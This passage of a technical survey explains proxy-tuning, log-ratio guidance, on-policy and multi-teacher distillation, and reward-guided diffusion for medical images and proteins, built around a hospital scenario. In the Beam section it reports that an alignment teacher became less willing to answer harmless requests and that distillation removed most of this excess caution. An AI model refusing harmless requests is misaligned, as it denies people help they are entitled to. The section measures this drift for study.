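| 70B target, guided | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B target, tuned directly | 89.2 | 67.6 |

Guidance greatly improved the target models, but the guided models beat the specialist alone in only one of four comparisons. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised. If a hospital's small medical model behaved like this code specialist, using that model alone would be the sensible choice.

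The combination did better when the large model contributed its own knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to answer trivia questions in a set format scored 55.8%. Guiding the 70-billion-parameter model with the change produced by that fine-tuning gave 62.7%, almost equal to the 63.1% from tuning the large model directly. Guidance from a model tuned on physicians' preferences therefore seems more promising than guidance from one trained mainly on additional medical text.

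This method does transfer some new knowledge. Liu, Han and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on news articles retrieved for a set of recent questions, then used the resulting change in the model to guide GPT-3.5, whose training data ended earlier. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. A hospital trying to convey a new anticoagulant protocol would need a much larger effect, and could put the protocol in the prompt instead.

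#### Cost and access

All three models have to run for every token. When they ran one after another, generation took about 2.4 times as long with a 13-billion-parameter target and 1.5 times as long with a 70-billion-parameter one. In a pilot test, running them in parallel restored roughly normal speed but required three graphics processors instead of one.

The method also needs all of the target model's logits, which models available only through an API rarely provide. GPT-3.5's API returned only the five most probable tokens, so the news experiment had to use multiple-choice questions.

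#### Models with different vocabularies

Adding logits token by token works only if the models divide text into the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by converting each model's next-token predictions into predictions of the next byte, which in English text is a single character. If a model gives the next token "milligrams" a probability of 0.5, "micrograms" 0.3 and "tablets" 0.2, the next character is "m" with probability 0.8. The method also tracks the different tokens that could cover a half-finished word.

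They used the difference between the instruction-tuned and base versions of OLMo2-1B to guide the Llama-3.1-8B base model:

| Test | Target alone | Tuned auxiliary model alone | Guided target |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| Everyday instructions (AlpacaEval 2) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |

On the first two tests, the guided target did far better than either model alone. The target's starting score on general knowledge was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so guidance probably helped it answer in the required form and use knowledge it already had. On everyday instructions, the guided target did no better than the small model alone.

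The English text Hayase and colleagues used averaged about 4.5 characters per token, so generating text one byte at a time takes several times as many steps as generating it one token at a time. The method also requires running three models.

#### Leaving out the untuned model

Shen, Mao and colleagues, in *LLMdoctor*, guide a large frozen model with one small model instead of two. Despite the name, the method isn't specific to medicine. They first prompt the target to behave helpfully and then unhelpfully, and measure how much each token's log-probability differs between the two. Tokens with a large difference get a positive reward if they come from a response that people preferred and a negative one if people rejected it. The small model learns from these rewards, and during generation the next token's probability is proportional to

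$$\pi_{\mathrm{target}}^{\,a}\times\pi_{\mathrm{small}}^{\,b}$$

Shen and colleagues report better results than DPO. The formula takes less computation than proxy-tuning because it omits the untuned small model, but without that model it can't cancel the small model's original tendencies. With $a=b=1$ and the tuned auxiliary model as the small model, the three-answer example gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.62 and 0.03. Answer C loses most of its probability although tuning never changed it. Setting both exponents to 0.5 raises C to 0.11, but the result still depends on the small model's full distribution, not only on what it learned from the preferences. How much this matters depends on how thoroughly training on the token rewards has replaced the original tendencies.

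#### Image models

The same idea works for models that generate images by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. At each step, such a model calculates a velocity, which is the direction in which to change the noisy image. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, add the velocity difference between a small model's tuned and untuned versions to the velocity of a large, frozen one:

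$$v_{\mathrm{target}}+s\,(v_{\mathrm{tuned}}-v_{\mathrm{untuned}})$$

Taking the logarithm of the log-ratio formula turns its product into a sum, and the gradient of that sum is the direction in which to change the image to make it more probable. For all three models, the gradient is a simple function of the velocity with the same coefficients, so the coefficients cancel and leave the velocity difference.

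Their method, AlignGraft, runs the small models twice at each step, which adds little computation when the target is much larger. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it improved every reward that Xie and colleagues measured, and the guided target could outperform the tuned small model. Rewards that depend on the broad layout of an image transferred at moderate strength, while those that depend on fine detail needed greater strength.

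All three models must use the same compressed representation of images, the same text encoders and the same way of adding noise, which in practice limits AlignGraft to models from one family. Xie and colleagues prove that each step is exact under these conditions but, as with tokens, exact steps don't guarantee that finished images follow the formula exactly.

### A trial at the hospital

Guiding the target during generation is the easiest way to find out whether a log-ratio helps, because the hospital can change the strength without retraining anything. Physicians could compare guided drafts for 100 messages at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 with drafts from the untouched target and from the tuned auxiliary model alone. If the auxiliary model alone does as well as the guided target, the hospital doesn't need the larger model. Testing several strengths matters because stronger guidance isn't always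 better. In Liu, Han and colleagues' experiments, truthfulness kept rising with strength, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4 as the target began to decline more questions.

If guidance wins, the next step should depend on the number of messages. A hospital that drafts a few hundred replies a day can probably tolerate generation that takes one and a half times as long, and it can still switch the guidance off. A hospital with more messages could train the change into the target with Zhu and colleagues' loss, then have physicians compare the trained target with the guided one on new messages.

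## Using the auxiliary model as a token-by-token teacher

Researchers call it distillation when training pulls the target's next-token probabilities towards those of a teacher.

Suppose the teacher is a medical model and a reply so far reads "Stop the antibiotic and". The teacher gives "call" a probability of 60%, "contact" 39% and "wait" 1%. A hard label, such as the next word in a finished reply, would contain only one word, perhaps "call". The teacher's probabilities also show that "contact" is nearly as good and that "wait" is a mistake.

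### Forward and reverse KL divergence

KL divergence gives different answers depending on which model comes first. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ for the target and $v$ running over the vocabulary, the two versions are

$$\text{forward: }\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}\qquad\qquad\text{reverse: }\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it mainly penalises the target for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL uses the target's probability as the weight instead, which mainly penalises the target for putting probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The table compares two possible targets.

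| | "call" | "contact" | "wait" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | | |
| Target A | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Target B | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Forward KL favours A, which keeps both good words but wrongly tells one patient in five to wait, while reverse KL favours B, which has lost some variety but rarely makes that mistake. The choice matters when the target can't match the teacher exactly or training stops before it does. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* that forward KL is generally thought to make the target cover all of the teacher's options and reverse KL to make it settle on the most likely ones, though recent work questions how far this holds.

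### Training on the target's own text

Developers also have to choose the text on which to compare the two models. The simplest choice is fixed text, such as replies the teacher wrote in advance. But in use, the target continues its own text, including its mistakes. If the teacher would have avoided 1% of the target's tokens, about 95% of the target's 300-token replies contain at least one such token. After that token, the target is in a situation the teacher's replies never covered, and it may make more mistakes.

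On-policy distillation instead trains the target on its own text, so the target learns how to continue after its own mistakes. *USA* (2026) explains that this removes the mismatch between training and use. However, the target has to generate new text throughout training, and the teacher has to process all of it.

On-policy distillation with reverse KL is closely related to the log-ratio reward. For whole outputs, with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the target's starting point,

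$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Minimising the left-hand side is the same as maximising a log-ratio reward with a KL penalty at $\beta=1$. This reward compares the teacher with the target's starting point, not with the teacher's own untuned version. Where the target was initially better than the teacher, the reward therefore trains it to become worse. This probably explains why Feng and colleagues' small mathematics model made a stronger target worse when used as its teacher, but improved it when used to supply a log-ratio.

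The two rewards are identical if the teacher's untuned version is also the target's starting checkpoint. Most of the successful systems described below share a checkpoint in this way.

### Domain Alignment from Expert

Using a narrow teacher only on its own subject is one way to limit the damage it can do. Kothari, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *A Teacher Is Worth A Million Instructions*, did this at the online retailer Flipkart with a method called Domain Alignment from Expert. The expert is a 7-billion-parameter model that the team had tuned on e-commerce data. It did well on e-commerce tasks but was only average on public tests.

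The training set was fixed text, with 5,000 e-commerce samples and 45,000 general ones. The loss was the forward KL divergence from the specialist on e-commerce samples and from a frozen copy of the target on general samples. The frozen copy kept the target's general behaviour close to where it started. The table gives scores on three tests before and after this training. GPT-4 models graded all three tests, the last two of which cover general conversation and instructions.

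| Target | E-commerce (1 to 10) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 8.36 → 8.75 | 7.58 → 7.70 | 90.17 → 91.60 |
| 13 billion parameters | 8.40 → 8.95 | 7.70 → 7.90 | 92.67 → 93.04 |

The larger target improved even though its teacher was smaller. The general gains are small, and MT-Bench scores in the team's other distillation experiments had a standard deviation of up to 0.1 across repeated runs, so the safest conclusion is that general ability didn't suffer.

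The e-commerce gains are harder to attribute to the specialist because Kothari and colleagues didn't compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 50,000 samples. GPT-4 had also written the e-commerce data, so the specialist may have passed on patterns that a GPT-4 grader tends to score highly. Mixtral 8x7B, a larger general model that the team hadn't tuned for e-commerce, still scored higher, at 9.05.

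A smaller experiment in the same work gives better evidence that training on a teacher's token probabilities helps. Ordinary fine-tuning on 20,000 random chat samples brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 5.77 on MT-Bench. Training it instead to match the next-token probabilities of an instruction-tuned model of the same size, on the same samples, brought it to 6.71. The teacher had already received much more training than 20,000 samples provide, and its probabilities passed some of that benefit to the student.

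### Folding several specialists into one model

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation also assigns each prompt to the most suitable teacher, but trains on the target's own outputs. Developers first tune several specialists separately, usually from the same checkpoint. The target then answers each prompt, and the specialist for that subject supplies the token probabilities. The target ends up with most of the specialists' skills.

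The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual reasons for using specialist teachers. Reinforcement learning on all subjects at once must reconcile conflicting updates, and training on one subject after another makes the result depend on the order. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several large models built with specialist teachers, including DeepSeek-V4, which used more than ten. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) used seven.

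#### Solar Open 2

The Korean company Upstage used twelve teacher models, according to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Four covered preference and alignment: instruction following, human preference, safety, and abstention (declining to answer when the model doesn't know). The other eight covered reasoning and tool use. Upstage built each teacher with fine-tuning followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

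The target, a 250-billion-parameter model, then learned by minimising reverse KL over the whole vocabulary. Upstage added no other reward, so there was no grader for the target to exploit. Training also needed only one output per prompt, whereas methods such as GRPO compare a group of outputs. The drawback is that the objective doesn't reward outperforming the specialists, which Upstage accepted because it wanted to match them. Its main results compare the finished model with other companies' models, so they don't show how much of each specialist's ability the target retained.

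#### Beam

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does make that comparison. The company tuned two teachers for its 501-billion-parameter model, an "agentic" teacher for reasoning and tool use and an "alignment" teacher for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The agentic teacher supervised all mathematics and code, and the alignment teacher supervised all safety and conversation prompts. For instruction following, the system picked one of the two at random for each output.

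The target first had supervised fine-tuning on both teachers' data, including answers the teachers had written. Fine-tuning alone didn't bring it up to the teachers' performance, and distillation closed most of the remaining gap. The finished model scored 79.3 on an instruction-following test, against 77.3 for the alignment teacher. It scored 40.2 on one coding test, against 43.4 for the agentic teacher, and 67.1 on another, against 62.2.

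Safety behaviour didn't transfer as exactly. While Reflection AI trained the alignment teacher with reinforcement learning, the teacher's rate of refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. During distillation, the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 4.4% and the rate of answering harmless ones rose by 9.9%. The target therefore lost about half of the teacher's gain in refusals and most of its excess caution. That might be a good result for a chat model, but nobody chose it deliberately, and a hospital would want to measure such shifts directly.

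Reflection AI also checked whether the target had just learned to switch between two personalities depending on the prompt's style. It hid hard reasoning problems inside conversational messages and found no significant loss of reasoning ability. However, small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, sometimes had no effect, and the models needed stronger cues before they showed the alignment teacher's behaviour. A similar test at the hospital would be a message in which a patient asks about a bill and mentions chest pain in the last line.

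### Specialists that have moved far from the target

Specialists are easiest to combine when tuning has changed them only a little. Chang and colleagues cite work on text models in which averaging the specialists' weights recovered most of their gains, and careful training on fixed text did as well as on-policy training. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, studied a harder case at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, where large-scale fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had moved six specialists far from the 35-billion-parameter checkpoint they all started from.

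#### Token overlap

To measure the distance, Liang and colleagues had the target write answers and compared the two models' 32 most probable next tokens at each position:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\big|\text{Top}_{32}(\pi_\theta)\cap\text{Top}_{32}(\pi_T)\big|}{32}$$

If 24 of the 32 tokens are on both lists, the overlap is 75%. The reported overlap is the average over all the tokens the target had written. Before training, the target's overlap with its specialists ranged from 68.8% for general reasoning to 85.5% for perception (understanding images). When overlap is low, the teacher gives high probability to tokens that the target rates as very unlikely, and the target has difficulty learning from the teacher's probabilities.

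#### The recipe

The method has two stages. The first, consolidation, changes the plain procedure in four ways.

1. **Merged initialisation.** Training starts from the average of the weights of the original checkpoint and all six specialists, each counting for one seventh. This raised the overlap with every specialist, by 2.5 to 6.5 points.
2. **Query selection.** Each specialist teaches on prompts that it answers correctly and the original checkpoint gets wrong. For open-ended tasks, the team kept the prompts with the largest difference in rubric scores. Later in training, prompts that the target still fails come round again.
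3. **A frozen self-teacher.** A frozen copy of the merged starting model acts as a seventh teacher, on prompts that the original checkpoint could already answer. It keeps the target from drifting, much as a KL penalty does, and resembles the frozen copy in the Flipkart method.
4. **Equal weight for each teacher.** Answers to general reasoning prompts averaged 5,500 tokens and answers to perception prompts 1,100. A simple average over tokens would give each reasoning answer five times the influence, so the team averaged within each answer, then over each teacher's answers, and finally over teachers.

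The loss is reverse KL, computed on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens plus one category for everything else.

The second stage, refinement, improves skills that still lag after consolidation. Only general reasoning was far behind, so the team averaged the target's weights with those of the reasoning specialist. This raised the target's overlap with that specialist from 77.2% to 86.0%, but lowered its overlap with the domain-reasoning specialist to 78.1%. The team therefore used both specialists as teachers in a short second run, with a frozen copy of the consolidated target as the teacher for the other four subjects.

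#### How much of the gap it closed

Here the share of the gap recovered is measured from the original checkpoint's score up to the specialists' average score, with each specialist tested in its own domain. Liang and colleagues ran the earlier methods themselves on the same specialists.

| Method | Average score | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 70.10 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
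| Distillation on the specialists' own text | 70.96 | 24.2% |
| Plain multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Best weight merging | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| New method, first stage only | 73.36 | 91.3% |
| New method, both stages | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Specialists | 73.67 | 100% |

On-policy training by itself raised the share only from 24.2% to 30.0% with the same loss, a smaller gain than one would expect from the usual argument for it. After training with the plain version, the target scored lower than the original checkpoint on business tasks involving tools (69.26 against 72.90).

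The percentages also make the differences look large. The whole gap is 3.6 points, and the new method beats the best earlier one by 0.6 points. The average of 97.0% includes perception, where the target beat its specialist by 1.3 points, and would be about 91% without credit for that surplus. The lowest share for a single skill was 84%, for business tasks with tools.

Removing one element of the first stage at a time shows how much each contributed.

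| First stage | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Complete | 91.3% |
| Random prompts | 77.4% |
| Start from the original checkpoint | 71.4% |
| No self-teacher | 60.8% |
| Simple average over tokens | 60.7% |
| Forward KL | 44.6% |

Random prompts gave a lower training loss and a higher overlap than selected prompts, but the target learned less from them, probably because it already agreed with the specialist on most of them. A team therefore cannot use loss or overlap to decide which version of the target to keep. Liang and colleagues used test scores instead.

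Chang and colleagues rank the design choices differently. In their experiment with five specialists in image tasks, the starting point mattered more than any later choice they tried. A merged start and a simple recipe closed 67% of the remaining gap in 50 updates, compared with 27% for an established method with the same number of updates. But merging alone had closed 74% of the distance from the base model to the specialists in their experiment, compared with 24% in Kuaishou's. If merging closes most of the distance, less of it remains for the other choices to close.

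#### Medicine and law

Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with public data and a 4-billion-parameter target. The five specialists included one for medical exam questions and one for legal questions. The average share was 97.5%, but nearly half of the total gap came from one tool-use test, on which the target did better than its specialist. The medical and legal results were weaker.

| | Medical questions | Legal questions |
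|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 69.5 | 61.8 |
| Plain multi-teacher distillation | 67.2 | 63.9 |
| Best earlier method | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| New method, both stages | 77.3 | 71.6 |
| Specialist | 80.7 | 73.4 |

The new method recovered 70% of the gap in medicine and 84% in law. The plain version made the target worse at medicine than before training. The medical specialist had the lowest initial overlap of the five, 66.2%, so the hospital should measure overlap before committing to this method. If the overlap is already high, simple averaging may be enough.

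### What the method requires

As in proxy-tuning, the teacher and target must divide text into the same tokens. MNN-Pocket's four teachers also share its architecture and conversation format. Merged initialisation further requires the models to share an architecture and an ancestor. Liang and colleagues leave teachers of other kinds and sizes to future work.

The hospital also needs access to the teacher's probabilities. Using only the probability of the token the target wrote takes less compute, and most large multi-teacher systems do this, according to Chang and colleagues. But in the Kuaishou experiment, it lowered the recovered share from 91.3% to 72.6%.

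Storing the teacher's full probability distributions takes a lot of memory. For Solar Open 2, which has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, storing them at every position of one small batch would take about 26 gigabytes. Upstage instead transmits the teacher's last internal state, which is 48 times smaller, and rebuilds the probabilities a piece at a time. Its twelve teachers also don't all fit on the graphics processors at once, so the system keeps one loaded and swaps in the others from ordinary memory. A hospital with a small target model and one teacher would find this much easier. Kuaishou's two stages took 585 processor-hours, or about 18 hours on 32 graphics processors.

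### Where the expert labels go

Distillation itself needs few prompts and no expert labels. In *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), each teacher wrote 64 questions, and training on them produced 86% of the gain from real data in mathematics, 79% in instruction following and slightly more than the full gain in coding. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) reports that 1,024 mathematics prompts worked as well as a set 17 times larger, because the target writes a new answer each time a prompt is used. Query selection does need a person or system to judge which answers are correct, and Liang and colleagues used a general AI judge.

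Most of the effort goes into building the specialists, and developers mostly had plenty of data for this. Upstage trained its specialists on tasks whose results a program can check, while Kuaishou used large-scale fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reflection AI relied on people to define good conversation. Every two weeks it collected new ratings of answers to 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair, and used the ratings to recalibrate the grader that trained the alignment teacher.

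These experiments therefore show that a target can learn what a specialist has learned, but not that a specialist can be built from fewer expert labels. Suppose the hospital's few hundred judgements produce a specialist with half the gain that full physician supervision would bring. Distillation that transfers 97% of the specialist's gain would give the target 48.5% of the full gain, along with the specialist's mistakes and possibly some unintended traits. The physicians' next hundred hours would do more good improving the specialist than refining the transfer.

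## Medical images and protein design

An expert label may be a pathologist's verdict on an image. In protein design, a laboratory measurement replaces the expert's verdict. A pathologist can judge a small image in seconds, so a project can collect thousands of verdicts. A measurement is closer to the truth than an opinion, but *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* (Yang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most laboratory tests yield only 100 to 1,000 measurements per round.

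### How a reward enters a diffusion model

Many image and protein generators are diffusion models. In training, developers add a known amount of random noise to a real image, and the model learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of what it estimates to be noise, and repeats until a clean image remains. The same procedure can produce the atomic coordinates of a protein. A version for sequences masks or swaps amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. This training only teaches the model to resemble its data, so a reward has to come in separately:

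- **Weighting.** The model trains on its own outputs, and those with higher scores count for more.
- **Backpropagation.** If the grader is a neural network, developers can calculate how each of the generator's weights affects the score and adjust the weights directly.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Each noise-removal step counts as a decision, and the finished output earns the reward.
- **Preference pairs.** DPO needs the log-probability of each output, which takes too much computation for a diffusion model. Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026), in *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, use a common approximation, which replaces the log-ratio between the target and the reference policy with the difference in how well they predict the noise.

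Developers can also leave the weights alone and steer the generation itself, as AlignGraft does with a log-ratio.

### A pathologist's verdicts on bone marrow cells

Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023) give an early medical example in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*. They wanted synthetic images of bone marrow cells, which researchers could share more easily than patients' data. They trained a diffusion model on 2,048 real images, 128 for each of 16 cell types. Its images looked realistic, but many had the wrong colouring or nucleus shape for the cell type.

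A pathologist labelled 3,936 of the synthetic images as plausible or implausible, based on seven features such as cell size and nucleus shape. To save time, the pathologist gave each image one overall label instead of one for each feature. At 15 seconds per image, the labelling would take about 16 hours.

Sun and colleagues then trained a grader to predict the verdict from the image and its intended cell type. They also gave it real images with randomly assigned cell types and marked the mismatches as implausible, which added training examples without using any of the pathologist's time. The diffusion model then trained to minimise

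$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}\big[r(x,c)\,\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $c$ its cell type and $r$ the plausibility that the grader predicts. A synthetic image with a predicted plausibility of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is ordinary training on real images, which keeps the model from learning only from its own output.

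A pathologist judged 400 images the model generated before this training and 400 it generated afterward, and the share judged plausible rose from 21% to 75%. It rose from 16% to 100% for basophils but only from 12% to 40% for monocytes, although each of these four percentages is based on 25 images.

The starting figure of 21% is suspiciously low, because in the first round of labelling the pathologist accepted 38% of the images from the same untuned model (1,484 of 3,936). The drop is far too large for sampling error, so the pathologist's standard probably became stricter between the two rounds. Anyone repeating the experiment should mix images from both versions of the model in random order and have the pathologist judge them in one sitting.

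Sun and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the grader or the pathologist's later verdicts. They trained classifiers to recognise the 16 cell types from synthetic images, then tested them on real images they had set aside. The table gives F1 scores, which balance missed cells against false alarms.

| Images used to train the classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, before feedback | 60.3 |
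| Synthetic, after automatic feedback | 63.5 |
| Synthetic, after the pathologist's feedback | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

The pathologist's feedback closed 83% of the gap to real images. Automatic feedback from a model that only checked whether an image matched its cell type closed 17%, so most of the benefit came from the pathologist's knowledge. Even a tenth of the labels, about 390, improved the classifier considerably.

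The pathologist also taught the model to distinguish two forms of neutrophil, a white blood cell, that the original training labels had grouped together. The distinction matters because a high share of one form can be a sign of acute infection. After the pathologist labelled examples of each, the model learned to generate either form on request.

### CRAFT: a checklist in place of a pathologist

Chung, El Darzi and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, did without verdicts on synthetic images. They used multimodal language models to write a description of each training image and a checklist of visible signs for each disease. Their grader is MedSigLIP, a medical model that converts images and text into lists of numbers, placing matching items close together. Its reward averages four quantities:

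1. how closely the synthetic image matches the description
2. how closely it matches the disease's checklist
3. the log-probability that a simple classifier, built on MedSigLIP, gives the correct diagnosis
4. how closely the image resembles the real image behind the description.

Training backpropagates this reward through only the last noise-removal step. Chung and colleagues tested the method on skin photographs, chest X-rays, breast tissue and retinal images. They kept MedSigLIP out of the main evaluation and recalculated the four measures with SigLIP, a related general model. CRAFT scored highest every time, including when they repeated this for skin and chest images with MetaCLIP2, a model from a different family.

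This is a safeguard against exploiting one model's quirks, but every evaluation used the same descriptions and checklists. If a checklist leaves out an important sign, changing the model that applies it won't help. On retinal images, CRAFT's output also matched the descriptions and checklists better than the real images did, and a classifier identified the intended diagnosis in 84% of CRAFT's images and 78% of real ones. Chung and colleagues point out that real images don't set an upper limit on these measures, since the scores depend on wording. The synthetic images may also score higher because they exaggerate the signs of disease.

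Two physicians judged the chest X-rays, but no one judged the skin, tissue or retinal images. The physicians ranked the images for 100 cases without knowing which method had produced each one, and they put CRAFT first in 67% of cases. Unlike the pathologist's verdicts on bone marrow cells, these rankings can't show whether the top image was good or just the best of several bad ones.

The practical benefit varied too. When Chung and colleagues added synthetic images to a classifier's training data, CRAFT beat the best alternative by 4.3 percentage points on breast tissue. On chest X-rays its lead was 0.4 points, or about two of the 495 test images.

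### A language model as the clinical expert

A synthetic expert is a language model that makes judgements in place of a human specialist. *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling* (Schächter, Pechmann and colleagues, 2026) used one for spinal muscular atrophy, a rare disease that weakens children's muscles. Doctors divide the disease into three main types by severity. The same abilities can point to different types at different ages, so it is hard to write down a rule for assigning a type.

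The target model was a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses the record of a clinic visit into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. A reconstruction can be numerically close to the original but still change its meaning, for example by moving a child from type 2 to type 3.

The language model read each child's age and motor abilities and chose between two categories at a time. The four categories were the three types and "presymptomatic", so asking about every pair in both orders took twelve questions per record. Some answers contradicted each other, such as choosing type 1 over type 2 but also type 3 over type 2, and the team left those records out of the next step. The most consistent model, Gemma-4-31B, gave coherent answers for about 90% of records and reached the same final category in both orders for 93%. The smallest model was close to random.

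A language model is too slow to consult at every training step, and its verdicts don't show how to adjust the target's weights. Schächter and colleagues therefore trained a small surrogate network $S$ to predict the verdicts, which it did correctly for more than 90% of held-out records with the best language models. They then added a penalty to the target's loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(S(y),\,S(\hat y)\big)$$

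Here $y$ is the original record, $\hat y$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is a symmetric version of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to about 0.69. Suppose the surrogate assigns the original a 90% probability of type 2 and 10% of type 3, and assigns the reconstruction 40% and 60%. The divergence is about 0.15, and training pushes the reconstruction back towards type 2.

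The share of reconstructions that changed category fell from about 11% to 7%. But the surrogate assigned the categories, so the drop mainly confirms that training reduced the loss as intended. Stronger evidence comes from predicting whether a child would learn to sit, stand or walk within a year. The target's compressed records predicted these milestones better with a moderate penalty than without one, though the strongest penalty made some results worse. The milestones came from a patient registry, so the language model couldn't influence them. But they are closely related to the disease types, which doctors define partly by whether a child can sit or walk.

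Schächter and colleagues tested the language model's verdicts for consistency and left stronger clinical validation to future work. They acknowledge that consistent verdicts can be clinically wrong. The surrogate would pass any such errors on to the target. Having a specialist judge about 200 of the records would give a fair estimate of the language model's accuracy.

### Guiding a protein generator

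A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds, so a chain of 119 has $20^{119}$ possible sequences, and only a tiny fraction of them work. A generator trained on natural proteins knows roughly which sequences are plausible but not which ones do a particular job best. For that, researchers measure a few hundred variants in the laboratory and fit a predictor $f$ to the results. Guidance then draws sequences $x$ with a probability proportional to

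$$p(x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the generator. This is the exact solution of the training objective with the generator as the reference policy and the predictor as the reward. Here, though, the predictor acts during generation and the generator's weights never change.

*ProteinGuide* (Xiong, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea one step at a time. Suppose the generator gives three amino acids probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at some position, and the predictor estimates that the finished protein would be active with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each pair gives 0.05, 0.09 and 0.02. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become about 0.31, 0.56 and 0.13, so the second amino acid is now the most likely.

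The simplest alternative is to generate many sequences and keep those with the best predictions. This is very inefficient when good sequences are rare. If one in 10,000 has the desired property, a team must generate about 10,000 to find each one. Fine-tuning on the best variants avoids this problem, but Xiong and colleagues warn that it can overwrite the model's general knowledge, such as what makes a protein stable, and tends to produce sequences similar to those the laboratory has already measured.

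They tested their method in living cells on an adenine base editor, an enzyme that changes single letters of DNA. They measured 2,000 variants, fitted a predictor to the results and used it to design new editors. One round of guided design gave more efficient editing than seven earlier rounds of directed evolution, in which researchers repeatedly mutate a protein and keep the best variants. They measured this improvement in the laboratory, so a flaw in the predictor could not have produced it.

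### Guidance or preference tuning?

Yang and colleagues compared guidance with DPO when only 200 labelled sequences were available. They tested both on an enzyme, where 15 positions could change, and a fluorescent protein, where all 119 could. Guiding diffusion models generally produced fitter sequences than applying DPO to a protein language model. DPO did poorly on the fluorescent protein and worked well on the enzyme at only one of the settings tried. The best guidance methods had one setting to tune, and each run took minutes.

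The study didn't test DPO on the diffusion models, so some of the difference may come from the generators. It also did no new laboratory work and instead used a predictor fitted to many more measurements (75,618 for the enzyme and 6,842 for the fluorescent protein). This resembles the experiments in which Gao and colleagues treated a large grader's score as the truth. Yang and colleagues advise relying more on the comparisons between methods than on the absolute scores.

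In a second experiment, they generated 100 sequences per round and used the results to refit ten predictors. They guided each new sequence with one of the ten, chosen at random. This produced fitter sequences than using a single predictor, perhaps because one predictor's mistake could no longer misdirect the whole search.

#### Making DPO cheaper

*g-DPO* (Ferragu, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) addressed a different problem with DPO. DPO trains on pairs, but variants are measured individually, and 474 measured variants can form 112,101 pairs. *g-DPO* grouped variants with mutations at similar positions and compared them only within each group. It also estimated the probabilities of several variants in one pass by masking every position where they differ.

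Training finished 1.7 to 5.4 times faster than with ordinary DPO. The team then made some of the designs in the laboratory. It tested the heat stability of an enzyme, for which it had 474 measured variants, and the production of an antibody fragment, for which it had 76. Designs from the two methods did not differ significantly.

This method trains the generator directly on the measurements, without guidance from an auxiliary model, although predictions helped determine which designs were tested in the laboratory. The results show that the shortcut loses little performance compared with ordinary DPO, but not whether guidance would have made better use of the same 76 or 474 measurements.

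#### How many evaluations DPO needs

Kalisz and colleagues varied the number of evaluations allowed from 20 to 1,000. Their target model was Boltz-2, a large diffusion model that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. The main experiment scored each predicted structure of the protein calmodulin by its similarity to the known structure, with 1 being a perfect match. This quick comparison stood in for evaluations that can take days, such as a detailed simulation.

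With 100 evaluations or fewer, DPO was no better than generating that many structures and keeping the best tenth, which scored about 0.60. DPO reached 0.71 with 1,000 evaluations. A steering method that repeatedly copies promising structures during generation reached 0.73. The best method, O3, levelled off at about 0.81. It searches among blends of the starting noise that produced the best early structures and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

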